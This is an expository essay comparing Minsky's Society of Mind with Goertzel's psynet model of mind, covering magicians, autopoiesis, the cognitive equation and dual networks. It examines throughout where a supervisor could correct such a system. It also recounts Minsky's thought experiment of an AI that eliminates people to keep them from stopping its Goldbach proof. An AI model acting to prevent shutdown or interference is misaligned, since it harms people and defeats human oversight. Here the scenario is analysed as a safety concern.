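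### Creating and destroying agents

In Minsky's theory, people inherit their first agents and acquire others, such as K-lines and censors, through learning. Older agencies influence how newer ones develop. Much mental growth consists of adding new managers for existing skills, which Minsky called Papert's principle. But an ordinary agent such as Add only switches on existing agents, whereas the psynet model's magicians routinely produce new ones.

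The two designs also differ in what happens to the losers of a conflict. Minsky wrote that other agents take control and the losers are "dismissed", but a dismissed agency can keep working internally and be ready to "seize a later opportunity". In the psynet model, losers can disappear, either because they are forgotten or because some magicians have matching "antimagicians" that can annihilate them.

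To explain magicians to programmers, Goertzel compared them with the actors of the computer scientist Gul Agha. Agha's book *Actors* describes programs that consist of many independent parts running at the same time. When an actor receives a message, its response has three components:

- a finite set of messages to other actors
- a new behavior, which determines how it will respond to the next message
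- a finite set of new actors

A counter is a simple example. If it is at 5 and receives the message "add one", it sends nothing, creates nothing and becomes a counter at 6. If the next message is "report", it sends back the number 6 and stays unchanged.

Goertzel considered a magician in a digital computer to be an actor that can also destroy itself and carry on complex activity when no messages are coming in. He regarded magicians in general as a broader class than actors, because he wanted the model to cover human brains too. He thought brains might well be quantum systems, whose randomness could allow infinitely many possible messages.

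The ability to self-destruct does not quite match his basic statement of the model, in which magicians destroy one another. In a program that runs on messages, the two could be equivalent, since one magician could send another a message that triggers its self-destruction. The capacity for independent activity matters more to anyone supervising the system. An actor changes only in response to a message, so a supervisor could explain everything that happened to it from the program and a complete log of messages. A magician can also change between messages, for reasons that would not be in the log.

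The actor model suggests another possible reason why Goertzel's magicians resemble Minsky's agents. Goertzel could have absorbed a similar picture of many small interacting processes from computer science in general, rather than from *The Society of Mind*. Minsky's acknowledgments list Carl Hewitt, who originated the actor model, among the MIT students who gave him ideas.

### What "emergence" explains

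Minsky began his book by asking how intelligence can emerge from nonintelligence, but he distrusted emergence as an explanation. He suspected that words like "holistic" and "gestalt" mainly serve to "anesthetize a sense of ignorance". His example was a wooden box that holds a mouse. No single board has any "mousetightness", but the box is not mysterious, because each board blocks one direction and together they block them all. In his glossary he wrote that further research usually explains such effects completely by the interactions among the parts. He saw no important principles that emergent phenomena had in common, apart from people's inability to understand them at the time.

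Goertzel could have accepted the explanation of the box, because his emergent patterns also depend on relations between parts. He went further by making emergence help determine which processes stay where they are in the network. He defined the "structural fitness" of an organism as the amount of pattern that emerges between it and its surroundings. A camouflaged moth on a tree is structurally fit in this sense, because the moth and the bark have similar markings. A magician's surroundings are its neighbors in the network, and the better it fits them, the more likely it is to keep its place.

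Minsky and Goertzel disagreed more deeply about whether minds have general laws of organization. Minsky expected psychology to need hundreds of small theories. Goertzel claimed that the processes of any working mind must organize themselves into larger structures, above all the dual network. If Minsky was right, the builders of an artificial mind have to work out its mechanisms one by one, which is slow but gives them many chances to decide how it will behave. They have less control if Goertzel was right, because much of the mind's organization then arises without being designed.

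The contrast was less sharp in practice. Minsky's agencies develop during childhood without a programmer, while Webmind's engineers wrote specialized magicians for reasoning, language and numerical data. Goertzel held that intelligence would emerge only from the right mix of these.

### Where a supervisor could intervene

Minsky's design has obvious places for controls. An engineer who knew of a dangerous line of thought could install a censor against it or adjust what the B-brain watches for. Minsky also thought that minds need barriers between their parts. He argued that if people could switch off hunger or pain, the species would soon die out, so evolution must have removed the direct connections. People have to manage themselves indirectly instead, as Minsky did when he once kept himself awake over a problem by imagining that a rival was about to solve it.

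Minsky was particularly wary of changes to a person's ideals. People can reverse an ordinary decision that turns out badly, but after a change of ideals "nothing is left to turn you back". He suggested that the agents behind our longest-lasting ideals, which form in infancy, are hard to change for this reason. He was writing mostly about people, but he also said that every learning machine needs some protection against getting stuck in a single rewarding activity. Goertzel planned for Webmind to rewrite its own source code, which would eventually have given it the kind of access to itself that Minsky considered dangerous.

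The basic psynet model relies on selection among magicians and on control from higher levels, with no special class of censors. Goertzel wrote that higher-order magicians can "explicitly represent and control groups", so that selection can act on a whole group at once. He thought this would let a mind evolve much more efficiently than an ecosystem. A supervisor could try to influence the outcome through the system's goals and surroundings, or by adding magicians that restrain others.

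Structural fitness alone would not favor benevolence, however, because it measures how well a process fits its neighbors, not how it affects people. A set of harmful processes that fitted one another well would score highly, and deleting one might not help, since the others could produce it again. Minsky's design has a different weakness, which is that a censor suppresses an agency without removing it.

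Minsky raised a harder problem in 2000, after hearing Yudkowsky speak on Friendly AI at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a group concerned with future technologies. Yudkowsky (2000) recalled the warning in *Re: "friendly AI" research*, a mailing-list message of 24 October. It was roughly that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture might wipe everyone out to keep them from interfering. The conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is not dangerous in itself. But people might switch the machine off or take away its computers, so getting rid of them would make success more likely, and the goal of finding a proof includes no reason to spare them.

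Yudkowsky was not impressed, and described Minsky as still at the stage of a subgoal "stomping on a supergoal". A supergoal is the goal from which all a system's other goals derive their value. His objection seems to be that an AI that wanted the proof only to help people would gain nothing by killing them for it. That is true as long as the AI wants the proof only for that reason, but Minsky's example still applies to an AI that treats the request as an end in itself, or comes to do so.

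Minsky's own mechanisms would give limited protection in such a case. Censors learn from mistakes, but nobody would survive this one to correct the machine. Engineers could install a censor beforehand, but they would have to foresee the many trains of thought that lead to the plan. A B-brain that knew nothing of the outside world would see steady progress towards a proof, with no loops or confusion to interrupt. In a psynet, magicians that protected the calculation would serve the goal, so selection would tend to preserve them unless a higher goal counted against what they did.

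## Autopoiesis and chaos theory: thoughts as systems that remake themselves

Goertzel (1996) wrote in *Mind as a Complex System* that magicians in a psynet "quickly perish", so a thought can last only if its magicians keep producing one another. He had met this idea as a graduate student, in the library's books on General Systems Theory, a mid-century attempt to find laws common to systems of every kind. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had coined the term autopoiesis, or self-production, for it in the early 1970s to explain what makes a living thing alive.

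### A cell that mends its own wall

Maturana and Varela set two conditions for an autopoietic system. Its parts must form a network of processes that keeps producing those same parts, and they must mark the system off from its surroundings as a unit in space. A living cell meets both conditions. Its enzymes help make the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together so they can keep working. A car factory fails the first condition because it produces cars rather than its own parts.

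In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of the idea. Three kinds of particle (catalyst, substrate and links) move about at random on a grid:

1. A catalyst turns two nearby substrate particles into a link.
2. Links join into chains, and a chain can close into a ring around the catalyst.
3. Substrate can pass through the ring, but the catalyst and loose links cannot.
4. Links decay at random into substrate, which leaves gaps in the ring.
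5. Loose links inside the ring drift into the gaps and close them.

The ring can therefore outlast every link in it. When Barry McMullin and Varela rebuilt the program in the 1990s, they found that it needed a rule missing from the published description, which keeps loose links from joining together near the membrane. Without that rule, the links clump together inside the ring, and too few are free to mend the gaps.

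### From cells to magicians

Goertzel (1997), in *Dynamics, Evolution, Autopoiesis*, wrote that magician systems were philosophically much the same as autopoietic systems and the "component-systems" of the Hungarian theorist George Kampis. Kampis had suggested picturing Lego structures that act on one another to build new ones. He believed no program could fully describe such a system. Goertzel (1994), in *Self-Generating Systems*, replied that a program with some randomness could.

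In each step of a magician system, the magicians first act on one another to produce a provisional population. Then any magician that meets its antimagician disappears along with it, and the survivors form the next population. In the basic version, a magician lasts only one step unless it is produced again.

Goertzel worked out small examples with his friend Harold Bowman. One has three magicians:

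- Fanny turns herself into Geronimo, and Geronimo into Fanny.
- Geronimo turns herself into herself, and Fanny into Hattie.
- Hattie turns Fanny into Geronimo.

If all three magicians are present, they stay present. If someone removes Hattie, the other two remake her in a single step. If someone removes Fanny, the population shrinks to Geronimo and never recovers. Removing Geronimo has the same result, because Fanny and Hattie can make only Geronimo, who is then left alone. The trio is one attractor and Geronimo by herself is another, so an outsider who deletes a magician may unintentionally push the system from one to the other.

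### The missing membrane

The obvious objection to calling these magicians autopoietic is that they have no membrane. Varela raised this objection himself in *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979). He argued that autopoiesis involves the production of components and a boundary in space, and that it was a mistake to stretch the term to systems such as animal societies, which need not have either in that sense. For those systems, he preferred the broader notions of autonomy and organizational closure.

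Goertzel conceded that his use of "autopoiesis" might not match what Maturana and Varela intended, but he thought a slightly different meaning was better than another new word. In *Magician Systems and Abstract Algebras*, Goertzel (1997) reserved "true autopoiesis" for structures laid out in space, and the magicians of a psynet do have positions of a kind, since each has neighbors in the network. Varela also doubted whether any computation could be autopoietic. Goertzel answered that Varela had studied such systems with computer simulations.

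The best reply is probably that the argument about persistence requires only mutual production, whatever one calls it. But the membrane in the 1974 model also keeps new links near the gaps they have to repair and determines which particles belong to the cell. A group of magicians has no comparable boundary, so someone who wanted to delete a harmful thought from a psynet would first have to decide where that thought ended and its neighbors began.

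### The cognitive equation

The magicians of a mind mostly recognize patterns, and Goertzel (1994), in *The Cognitive Equation*, proposed a law of motion for this special case:

Sₜ₊₁ = F[ R(Sₜ) ∩ St( G[ R(Sₜ) ] ) ]

Sₜ is the set of processes that make up the system at time t. The rule produces the next set as follows:

1. The processes act on one another. Everything they produce goes into the set R(Sₜ), which Goertzel called the Raw Potentiality.
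2. G changes that set in some standard way, for example by discarding most of it at random.
3. St finds all the patterns in what remains. Since patterns are themselves processes, this gives another set of processes.
4. The sign ∩ keeps only those patterns that the system's own processes produced in step 1. Without this filter, the equation would credit a mind with noticing every pattern there is.
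5. F makes a last standard change, and the result is Sₜ₊₁.

Goertzel summed this up by saying that "time is the process of structure becoming substance". The patterns in the present population become the population of the next moment.

He called a set that survives this treatment intact a structural conspiracy. His example has two instructions, "Repeat x two times" and "Repeat x three times". If the doubling instruction acts on the tripling one, the result is the tripling instruction written out twice, which takes 40 characters. Storing the two instructions takes only 38, so the pair just qualifies as a pattern in the result. If the tripling instruction acts on the doubling one, the result takes 54 characters, a saving of 16. Each instruction therefore helps produce a result in which the pair is a pattern, so both survive.

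The example illustrates a simpler version of the equation, without step 4. It may not hold with step 4, because the instructions produce a pair of long repetitive strings rather than the instructions themselves. The instructions would pass the filter only if each copy inside a string counted as a separate product.

Goertzel called the probability that the dynamics preserve a conspiracy, when chance plays a part, its solidity. Suppose its solidity is 99 percent at each step. If the conspiracy cannot recover from damage, its chance of lasting 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and of lasting 1,000 steps about 1 in 23,000. A solid thought can therefore be short-lived, so a value that a designer wants to keep for years would also need some means of repair.

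The equation predicts very little because its behavior depends on F, G and the starting processes, all of which Goertzel left open. He also admitted that no mathematical theory was directly useful for exploring such systems, and wrote of the tools that "we must make them up as we go along".

### Deleting c

Goertzel's simplest example of a lasting thought has three magicians. Magicians a and b combine to make c, b and c make a, and a and c make b. Each soon perishes, but the other two, its "co-conspirators", recreate it just as quickly. The effect of an outside correction depends on how long a magician lasts, which Goertzel did not specify.

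Suppose that a supervisor deletes every copy of c from a running system, leaving a and b freshly made.

| | Magicians last one step | Magicians last two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the deletion | a, b | a, b |
| One step later | c | a, b, c |
| Two steps later | none | a, b, c |

With a lifetime of one step, a and b make c but are gone by the time it appears, so c has nothing to combine with and the system dies. With a lifetime of two steps, a and b are still there when c returns, and the system continues with all three.

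The supervisor probably wanted to keep a and b without c, but neither outcome gives her that. In the longer-lived system, deleting c once achieves nothing because it comes back. If she deletes it again as soon as it returns, a and b are already in their last step, so they make one more c and vanish, and that c soon perishes too. To keep a and b, she would first have to give them another source.

If c were a habit of asking users before acting, and a fault erased it, the designer would be glad to see it return. But self-production protects whatever the group contains, so relying on it to preserve good values would mean accepting that it could preserve bad ones too.

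The number of copies also matters. In the 1994 scheme, one antimagician eliminates its counterpart from the population, but in the algebra Goertzel published in 1997, it cancels only one copy. In his example, magicians A and B act on themselves and on each other, producing three copies of B and one anti-B, which leaves two copies of B. A correction that removes one copy at each step would not keep up with a group that makes three.

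### Selection as the opposing force

In the psynet model, evolution counteracts autopoiesis, or self-production, by continually creating variants and moving processes to new places in the network. Goertzel warned that the network becomes unstable if evolution dominates and static and unresponsive if autopoiesis dominates.

Goertzel needed a measure of fitness other than survival, since otherwise "survival of the fittest" means only that survivors survive. He used structural fitness, the amount of pattern that emerges between a process and its neighbors. He calculated emergence as a pattern's intensity in two things together minus its intensity in each alone. Suppose two neighboring magicians hold the same thousand random digits. An instruction to write those digits twice takes about 1,010 characters instead of 2,000, so its intensity in the pair is 990/2,000, or roughly 0.5. In either magician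 alone, its intensity is zero. A copy of a neighbor therefore scores about 0.5 while contributing nothing new. Goertzel recognized repetition as the simplest kind of emergence. He found symbiosis more convincing, because the two partners match so well that one can predict either from the other.

He concluded that a psynet evolves by natural selection, because the processes that fit their neighbors best are the most likely to keep their places. But his own definition of natural selection requires fitness to be associated with reproductive success, and a process doesn't reproduce by keeping its place. The link between fitness and staying put also holds largely by design, because the memory he describes relocates whatever fits badly. The link is better read as a specification for such a memory than as a discovery about minds.

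Nor would selection always oppose self-production, since harmful magicians that fit one another well also score highly.

### Beliefs that hold one another up

Goertzel applied all this to beliefs. In *From Complexity to Creativity*, a man called Joe believes that his girlfriend is beautiful, that he loves her and that she loves him, and each belief helps to produce the others. When Joe looks at a chair in shadow, his belief in the legs and his belief in the seat also produce each other. As a result, he sometimes sees a chair where there is none, but he can also recognize a real one from very little evidence.

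According to Goertzel, a group of thoughts can therefore persist either because it is useful for the mind's current goals or because it keeps producing itself. He thought many belief systems that people consider irrational survive mainly by producing themselves. Sensible belief systems also have to survive this way for a time, and he admitted that his theory did not solve the problem of telling good belief systems from poor ones.

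His account of the history of astronomy in *Chaotic Logic* has examples of both. Ptolemy's followers answered each awkward observation by adding circles to the paths of the planets, and kept their core beliefs that the Earth is central and that heavenly motion is circular. But a rule that eliminated every belief as soon as it ran into trouble would also have eliminated Copernicus's theory, because nobody could convincingly explain why things don't fly off a moving Earth until around the time of Newton.

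Goertzel measured this kind of mutual support by estimating how much strengthening each belief would strengthen or weaken each of the others in the same mind, then adding up the effects. He called the total coherence, and if it is positive, the beliefs form a belief system. Three beliefs have six such effects, because each can affect the other two. If five of the effects are +0.2 and one is −0.5, the total is +0.5, so the beliefs form a system despite the conflict. Coherence measures how much the beliefs support one another in the believer's mind, not whether they are logical or true.

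Checking whether beliefs are consistent is hard. Goertzel repeated a calculation that a computer the size of the universe could not determine whether a new belief was consistent with 600 densely connected ones. That holds for the worst cases and the methods then known. Programs now solve many practical problems of this type with far more than 600 statements, though no known method is fast for all of them.

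The theory grew out of a book about political ideologues by Goertzel's father, Ted. While collecting life stories for it in 1991, Ted was struck by how alike the ideologues seemed to think, whatever their cause, as Goertzel (1994) recounted in *Biological Metaphors of Belief*. Goertzel compared belief systems to immune systems. A stable belief system, he wrote, absorbs questions from lower levels of the mind so that the upper levels do not have to deal with them. That saves effort, but such a mind could also fail to notice that one of its assumptions had stopped being true. If a Webmind had once learned that frequent messages please its users, it might keep believing this after the users had lost patience. Goertzel saw dreaming as one remedy. In *From Complexity to Creativity*, dreaming helps to loosen the grip of thought-systems that have become too dominant.

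Joe is fictional, and Goertzel acknowledged that the astronomers' behavior has other explanations. These cases make the idea plausible but don't test it. Few would dispute that beliefs can support one another, but it is much less certain that they do so through anything like the cognitive equation.

### What a designer could foresee

Goertzel (1994), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of *Chaotic Logic*, was surprisingly cool about chaos theory. He had trained in the subject and thought that it had fewer well-developed applications than several obscure areas of mathematics. He mainly took from it the vocabulary of attractors, to which he added his own assumption that complex systems are unpredictable in detail but "interestingly predictable" in structure. (Bausch (2001), in *Goertzel*, a chapter on his theory, quoted this as "increasingly predictable", a stronger claim than the one in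 the online text.)

Goertzel explained the assumption by comparing the brain's strange attractor to a building with many compartments. Each compartment holds the states that give rise to similar patterns, such as a mood or a train of thought. The path through a compartment is chaotic, but some doorways are wider than others, so some moves between compartments are more likely.

If the picture is right, it allows a useful but limited forecast. Suppose a machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step of passing from its ordinary compartments into a dangerous one. A designer who knew this could predict that the machine would almost certainly do so within 100,000 steps (the chance is 99.995 percent), but not when. She could then reduce the chance at each step or decide not to run the machine. But she would first have to know that chance, and a trial of 1,000 steps would miss the danger about nine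 times in ten.

Goertzel wrote that there was no apparent way to work out the structure of such an attractor for a system with as many variables as a brain. He therefore turned from physical variables to mental processes, where the mathematics was even less developed. For programs that work by simulated evolution, a special case of magician systems, he wrote that "One just has to watch, wait and see", and adjust the settings if the result is bad, which is reasonable as long as a bad result does little harm.

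Mathematics does predict one kind of structure well. Goertzel drew on a theorem of Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi about networks with random links. In a network of a million processes with an average of 0.8 links each, the largest connected cluster has only a few hundred members. At an average of 1.2 links, it has over 300,000. Goertzel overstated the change, saying that nearly everything joins up as soon as the average passes 1. He inferred that large self-producing groups are unlikely below a threshold of this kind and almost inevitable well above it. A designer could use such a result to predict whether these groups will form, but not what they will be about. The theorem also assumes that links are more or less random, which in a mind they presumably are not.

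Antimagicians make general prediction harder. If Fanny turns herself into Hattie but turns Geronimo into anti-Hattie, then Hattie appears only when Geronimo is absent, which is the logical operation NOT. Goertzel and Bowman argued that with this and a similar device for AND, magicians can imitate any computer. For a fixed list of magicians, a designer could in principle check every possible population. Three magicians allow only 8 populations, but 300 allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If magicians can keep inventing new ones without limit, Alan Turing's work on computation implies that no general method can determine whether a given magician will ever appear.

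People can make mistakes even with three. In another example, Goertzel and Bowman stated that Geronimo and Hattie could never produce Fanny, although one of the spells they had just listed turns Hattie into Fanny.

Goertzel hoped that designers might one day steer such systems with a map. He described a population by the amount of each magician in it, and wrote one step as

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ² + k

where squaring means letting the population act on itself and k is a constant input from outside. In the simplest case there is one magician that copies itself and no input, so the amount is squared at every step. An amount of 0.99 shrinks to 0.00003 after ten steps, while 1.01 grows to about 26,600. A designer would map the starting points that avoid runaway growth, and test each planned change to see whether it stayed inside that region. Goertzel expected the region to have a fractal edge, intricate at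 every scale, so that near the edge a harmless change could lie very close to a disastrous one.

By this test, a population that dies out counts as viable because it never grows indefinitely. Goertzel suggested that similar maps could show other properties, such as whether every magician stays within set limits. A safety engineer would still have to express "does not harm people" as a condition on amounts of magicians, and it isn't clear how. Goertzel described the whole programme as "more a vision than a reality".

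Any such map also assumes the rules stay the same. In his argument with Kampis, Goertzel imagined a robot that rebuilds its own body and brain, making slight random errors each time. The errors accumulate, and after fifty years "there is no telling exactly what the robot will make of itself". He thought this "a wonderfully creative thing". Webmind was eventually supposed to rewrite its own code, so measurements of its doorways made before a rewrite might not apply afterward.

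## The dual network and its unproved conjectures

In *From Complexity to Creativity*, Goertzel conjectured that magicians can make a working mind only if they organize themselves into a dual network, which he called a "monster attractor". He had not mapped where a mind's dynamics lead, but if he was right, a builder would know the general structure of any artificial mind in advance. Goertzel split the conjecture into four hypotheses, and nobody seems to have settled any of them.

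### A library with two kinds of order

The subject headings in a library catalogue form a hierarchy, which puts a book on honeybees under Insects, Insects under Zoology and Zoology under Science. The cross-references form a web that links honeybees to pollination, wax and beekeeping, wherever those subjects fall in the hierarchy.

In *Chaotic Logic*, Goertzel illustrated the dual network with a library and its staff. A head librarian runs each discipline, assistants run its branches, and so on down. Each sets general goals for the people below and lets them choose their methods. In a mind, the hierarchy handles perception and control, while the associative web is memory. The two form a dual network only if the same links serve both, so that processes with the same supervisor are generally also close associates.

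Without this match, a supervisor could not search sensibly. Goertzel imagined a process in charge of recognizing shapes. If its circle recognizer has some success with an image and its square recognizer has none, it should next try something close to the circle in memory, such as an ellipse. That works only if the circle's neighbors are similar shapes under the same supervisor. If they were unrelated items, such as a smell or a tax rule, the partial success would not help the supervisor decide what to try next.

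The other reason to align the hierarchy with the web is upkeep. Goertzel wanted one operation, swapping parts of the network, to improve both memory and control. In a library arranged this way, moving a book to a better shelf also puts it under a different librarian. If the hierarchy and the web did not match, a repair to one would often damage the other.

The two networks can line up only if memory consists of clusters within clusters, which Goertzel called a fractal structure. Subjects in a library divide roughly this way. If every subject were equally close to every other, the library would have no natural departments to run. The fit is never perfect, since a book on beekeeping law belongs near both honeybees and property law. Goertzel allowed for breaks in the pattern and for processes that appear in several places.

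Goertzel did not think the structure itself was very original. After working it out, he came across a 1991 paper by James Albus, a robotics researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with a strikingly similar model. That two people reached much the same design suggests that it is sensible, but Goertzel also believed it was the only possible one. He argued that intelligence does not allow the kind of variety found in ways of getting about, such as legs and wheels.

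### The definition, with numbers

An appendix to the 1997 book defines how far a system is a dual network. Goertzel placed magicians at the nodes of a graph, a set of points joined by links, and counted nodes as neighbors if they are within a few links of each other. He measured the web by its "heterarchicality":

het G = the average, over all nodes, of v / |G|

Here v is the amount of emergent pattern between the magicians at a node and those at neighboring nodes, as far as the neighbors recognize it. |G| is the size of the network, presumably its number of nodes.

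For the hierarchy, he gave each node a level and defined

hier H = w · x / |H|²

The quantity w measures control. It is the total weight of the interactions in which a magician acts on another one level below it to produce a third two levels below it. The quantity x is the total emergent pattern that magicians recognize among the magicians two levels below them. The degree to which the system is a dual network is het multiplied by hier.

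If a library has ten nodes, and v is 5 at half of them and 3 at the rest, then v averages 4 and het is 4/10, or 0.4. If w is 10 and x is 5, hier is 50/100, or 0.5, and the library is a dual network to degree 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If the library lost all its associations, v would drop to zero and so would the degree, however strict the hierarchy. The degree would also be zero if the books were well connected but there were no librarians.

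The formula can give a network a lower score just because it is larger. If an identical library is added, with no links between the two, there are 20 nodes and v still averages 4, so het falls to 0.2. Both w and x double, so hier stays at 0.5. The degree is then 0.1, half its earlier value, although neither library has changed. With a million nodes and only a few neighbors for each, it would be close to zero, which is awkward because the hypotheses are about large dual networks. Goertzel could have avoided this by leaving out the division by |G|.

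A more serious problem is that the formula does not measure whether the hierarchy and the web line up, even though Goertzel considered that alignment essential. Because v, w and x are separate totals, a librarian who recognized patterns only among the zoology books but gave orders only about the law books could add as much to the score as one who did both jobs in the same department.

If a population of magicians comes without a graph, its degree is the best score on any graph that its interactions allow. Ten nodes can be linked in about 35 trillion ways, so the search could be long even for a small population. Goertzel called the definition "exceedingly unsightly" and blamed the mathematical language of the time.

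### Four hypotheses

A psynet, in the strict sense, is a dual network made of magicians. Goertzel's four hypotheses are:

- Psynet Hypothesis: a system "displays general intelligence if and only if" the psynet is a prominent pattern in it.
- Producibility Hypothesis: a large dual network is an attractor of the cognitive equation, Goertzel's rule for how a population of mental processes produces its successor.
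- Probable Producibility Hypothesis: this attractor is also "wide-basined", meaning that it has a wide basin of attraction.
- Exclusivity Hypothesis: the dual network is the only abstract structure for which the Probable Producibility Hypothesis is true.

The model depends most heavily on the Producibility Hypothesis. Goertzel wrote that if it were false, he would have to abandon the model as fundamentally unsound, because a mind could not keep the structure that supposedly makes it a mind. If the hypothesis were true, the model would be consistent, but someone would still have to show that real minds work that way.

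The Probable Producibility Hypothesis adds that a population with an arbitrary starting state is reasonably likely to become a dual network. If this were true, dual networks would form easily. If it were false and the plain version true, a dual network could last once it existed but would rarely form. Evolution must then have begun from a very special starting point, and an AI builder would have to choose one carefully.

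Goertzel thought the Exclusivity Hypothesis was at least as hard to prove as the Psynet Hypothesis, but he did not spell out what would follow from it. If it is true, any easily formed structure other than a dual network must be short-lived. A builder who relied on self-organization and got something stable would probably have a dual network, unless many attractors with narrow basins together covered most of the starting points. If it is false, a population could just as easily settle into some other lasting structure that the model does not describe.

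The Psynet Hypothesis is the most ambitious of the conjectures. It implies that every intelligent person, animal or machine contains a dual network, and that anyone who builds a prominent enough psynet has built a mind. An intelligent system without a dual network would refute it, as would a prominent psynet that was not intelligent. But Goertzel set no threshold for "prominent", so it is unclear whether the toy library's 0.2 should count.

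An earlier result of Goertzel's is also a problem for the 1997 conjecture. In *The Structure of Intelligence*, he made the same claim for a "master network", which combined the hierarchy and the web with processes such as induction, analogy and emotion. He stated a theorem that some master network can reach any given degree of intelligence, and noted that this holds even if the hierarchies have only one level and the network looks for solutions by random trials. A one-level hierarchy scores zero on the 1997 definition, which requires at least three levels. So a large enough machine could be intelligent without being a dual network. In 1993, Goertzel dealt with this by conjecturing that such machines would be physically impossible to build. The 1997 conjecture needs a similar restriction to machines that can physically be built, but its wording doesn't include one.

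The Psynet Hypothesis also seems hard to test. In 1993, Goertzel proposed testing it by showing that a system is intelligent, writing down the equations that govern it, working out all the patterns in it and checking whether the master network is prominent among them. He admitted that nobody could do this yet. The difficulty is partly one of principle, because no program can find the shortest description of every piece of data, and so no general method can find every pattern.

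He came closer to a prediction in 1997, when a Japanese laboratory planned to evolve an artificial brain for a robot kitten by 2002. He wrote that the psynet model suggested the kitten would be reasonably intelligent if and only if many of the brain's modules recognized patterns and formed a dual network. He declined to call this a prediction, because a kitten is so much simpler than a person. He said an intelligent kitten without a psynet would not disprove the model, but proof that the kitten needed one would be strong evidence for it. This is inconsistent, because if the second result would be strong evidence for the model, the first must be at least some evidence against it.

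### The inductive argument

Goertzel did offer an argument for the Producibility Hypothesis, which builds the dual network one level at a time:

1. Take a set of process systems, each of which is an attractor by itself.
2. Arrange them in a flat web, M.
3. Above M, put a second flat web, N, whose systems recognize the patterns that emerge between members of M.
4. M and N together are still an attractor, so one can add another level in the same way.

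Goertzel called this a theorem, but the book contains only the outline. The whole argument depends on step 4, which doesn't hold in general because systems that last alone may not last together. Suppose that magician a produces a copy of itself and magician b does the same, but b acting on a also produces an anti-a. Each persists alone, but together they produce a, b and anti-a. Then a and anti-a cancel, leaving only b. The argument therefore needs the condition that the members of M do not destroy one another, which Goertzel did not state. He also did not say what keeps producing the supervisors in N.

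The bottom level poses a further difficulty, which Goertzel had discussed in *Chaotic Logic*. The cognitive equation keeps only processes that are patterns in what the population produces. The raw sound of a bell is not a pattern in anything else in the mind, so it should vanish, and then the levels above it would collapse. Goertzel answered that "we can only see what we can make", meaning that higher processes must be able to recreate the sound.

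This led to his first version of the Producibility Hypothesis, which stated that, to a close approximation, any mental process that is not a pattern in another can be produced by one such pattern acting on another. He regarded this as a testable prediction about minds. A person's first taste of an unfamiliar fruit looks like a counterexample, though "approximation" allows some exceptions.

In the same chapter, he conceded that it is easy to conceive of dual networks that do not sustain themselves. The 1997 wording, "a large dual network is an attractor", could mean that all large dual networks are attractors or only that some are. His concession counts against the first reading. The second is much easier to believe, and a repaired version of the inductive argument might prove it, but a builder would learn from it only that some stable dual network is possible.

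Goertzel wrote that the argument makes the dual network "one configuration that the mind might get itself into". He added that nobody had ruled out other kinds of attractors, and he called this an important open question. In the appendix to the same chapter, he treats even the Producibility Hypothesis as unproved.

### Later work on the conjectures

Outsiders have written little about the model. Bausch summarized it in 2001 in a survey of social systems theory. In the preface to *The Hidden Pattern* (2006), Goertzel called his ideas about pattern and mind a philosophy and not "a scientific theory per se", but he thought experience could support or undermine them, as it can a research program.

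Goertzel returned to the mathematics in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020), where he defined a "coherent" dual network and called this the first rigorous treatment of the idea. He evidently did not consider his 1997 definition rigorous. The new definition does measure alignment. It compares two distances between each pair of items, one taken from the web and one recalculated from the patterns in the items, which can include their places in the hierarchy. Coherence is 1 minus a fraction, whose numerator is the sum of the differences between the two distances and whose denominator is the sum of the larger distance for each pair. If the web puts three pairs of items at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the patterns put them at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the differences add up to 0.2 and the larger distances to 1.7, so the coherence is about 0.88.

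The paper also has theorems about when patterns form a hierarchy. They approximately do so if grouping the steps that combine them differently gives the same result at about the same cost. Joining strings of letters meets the first condition, since "ab" followed by "c" is the same as "a" followed by "bc". Goertzel had to rework the formal sections completely after his colleague Alexey Potapov carefully read an earlier version.

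In the most interesting cases, a fully coherent network is a fixed point, but only in the sense that recalculating the distances gives the same distances again. None of this shows that a dual network is an attractor, because the paper does not address whether a population of magicians would settle into such a network or stay in it. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) still lists the dual network among the basic principles of mind.

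### What the size of the basin means for a builder

"Wide" also needs a definition. The three magicians in Goertzel and Bowman's example, Fanny, Geronimo and Hattie, can form eight starting populations, including the empty one. Two of these end as the full trio, four end as Geronimo alone, and two end with no magicians. If a builder includes each magician with a probability of 50 percent, the trio forms 25 percent of the time. If she raises that probability to 90 percent, the trio forms 81 percent of the time, because it needs only Fanny and Geronimo at the start. The rules are the same in both cases, so the width of a basin depends partly on how the builder chooses the starting population. Goertzel didn't specify how to choose it or what probability counts as "reasonably likely".

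He saw two ways to build a psynet, with a range of compromises between them. In the static approach, the programmer sets up a dual network and fills it with processes. A "governor" at each node monitors their results and changes or replaces them more often when they don't meet the needs of the levels above. In the dynamic approach, the programmer connects processes arbitrarily and waits for a dual network to emerge. He wrote that no one could yet tell which point on the range would work best.

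A wide basin favors the dynamic approach, since the structure would appear almost whatever the builder did and would grow back after moderate damage. But a builder who wanted some other structure, perhaps one easier to inspect, would have trouble keeping the system out of the basin. If the basin is narrow, the builder has to put most of the structure in by hand or find the right starting point, and a small mistake could lead to something quite different.

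The limited evidence suggests that the basin is narrow. In 1997, Goertzel considered the dual network far more sophisticated than anything an AI program had yet shown, so nobody had seen one form. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), he recalled spending a lot of time in the early 1990s on self-organizing programs for pattern recognition, which "did not lead to practical applications". A narrow basin could explain this, but slow computers or badly chosen processes would explain it just as well. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022), which describes the brain as a set of overlapping attractor networks, proposes that self-organization has to start from a state with a coarse overall structure, because otherwise it gets stuck in poor solutions. If the same is true of magicians, an arbitrary starting state won't work. But the theory is about neurons, and this claim is also only a proposal.

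Goertzel drew a comparison with children learning to talk. He treated a language as an attractor and recast the dispute about innate grammar as a question about the size of its basin of attraction. If the basin is large, children need no inborn knowledge of language, but if it is small, they may need some to start inside it. He added that nobody had estimated the basin's size, even for artificial languages.

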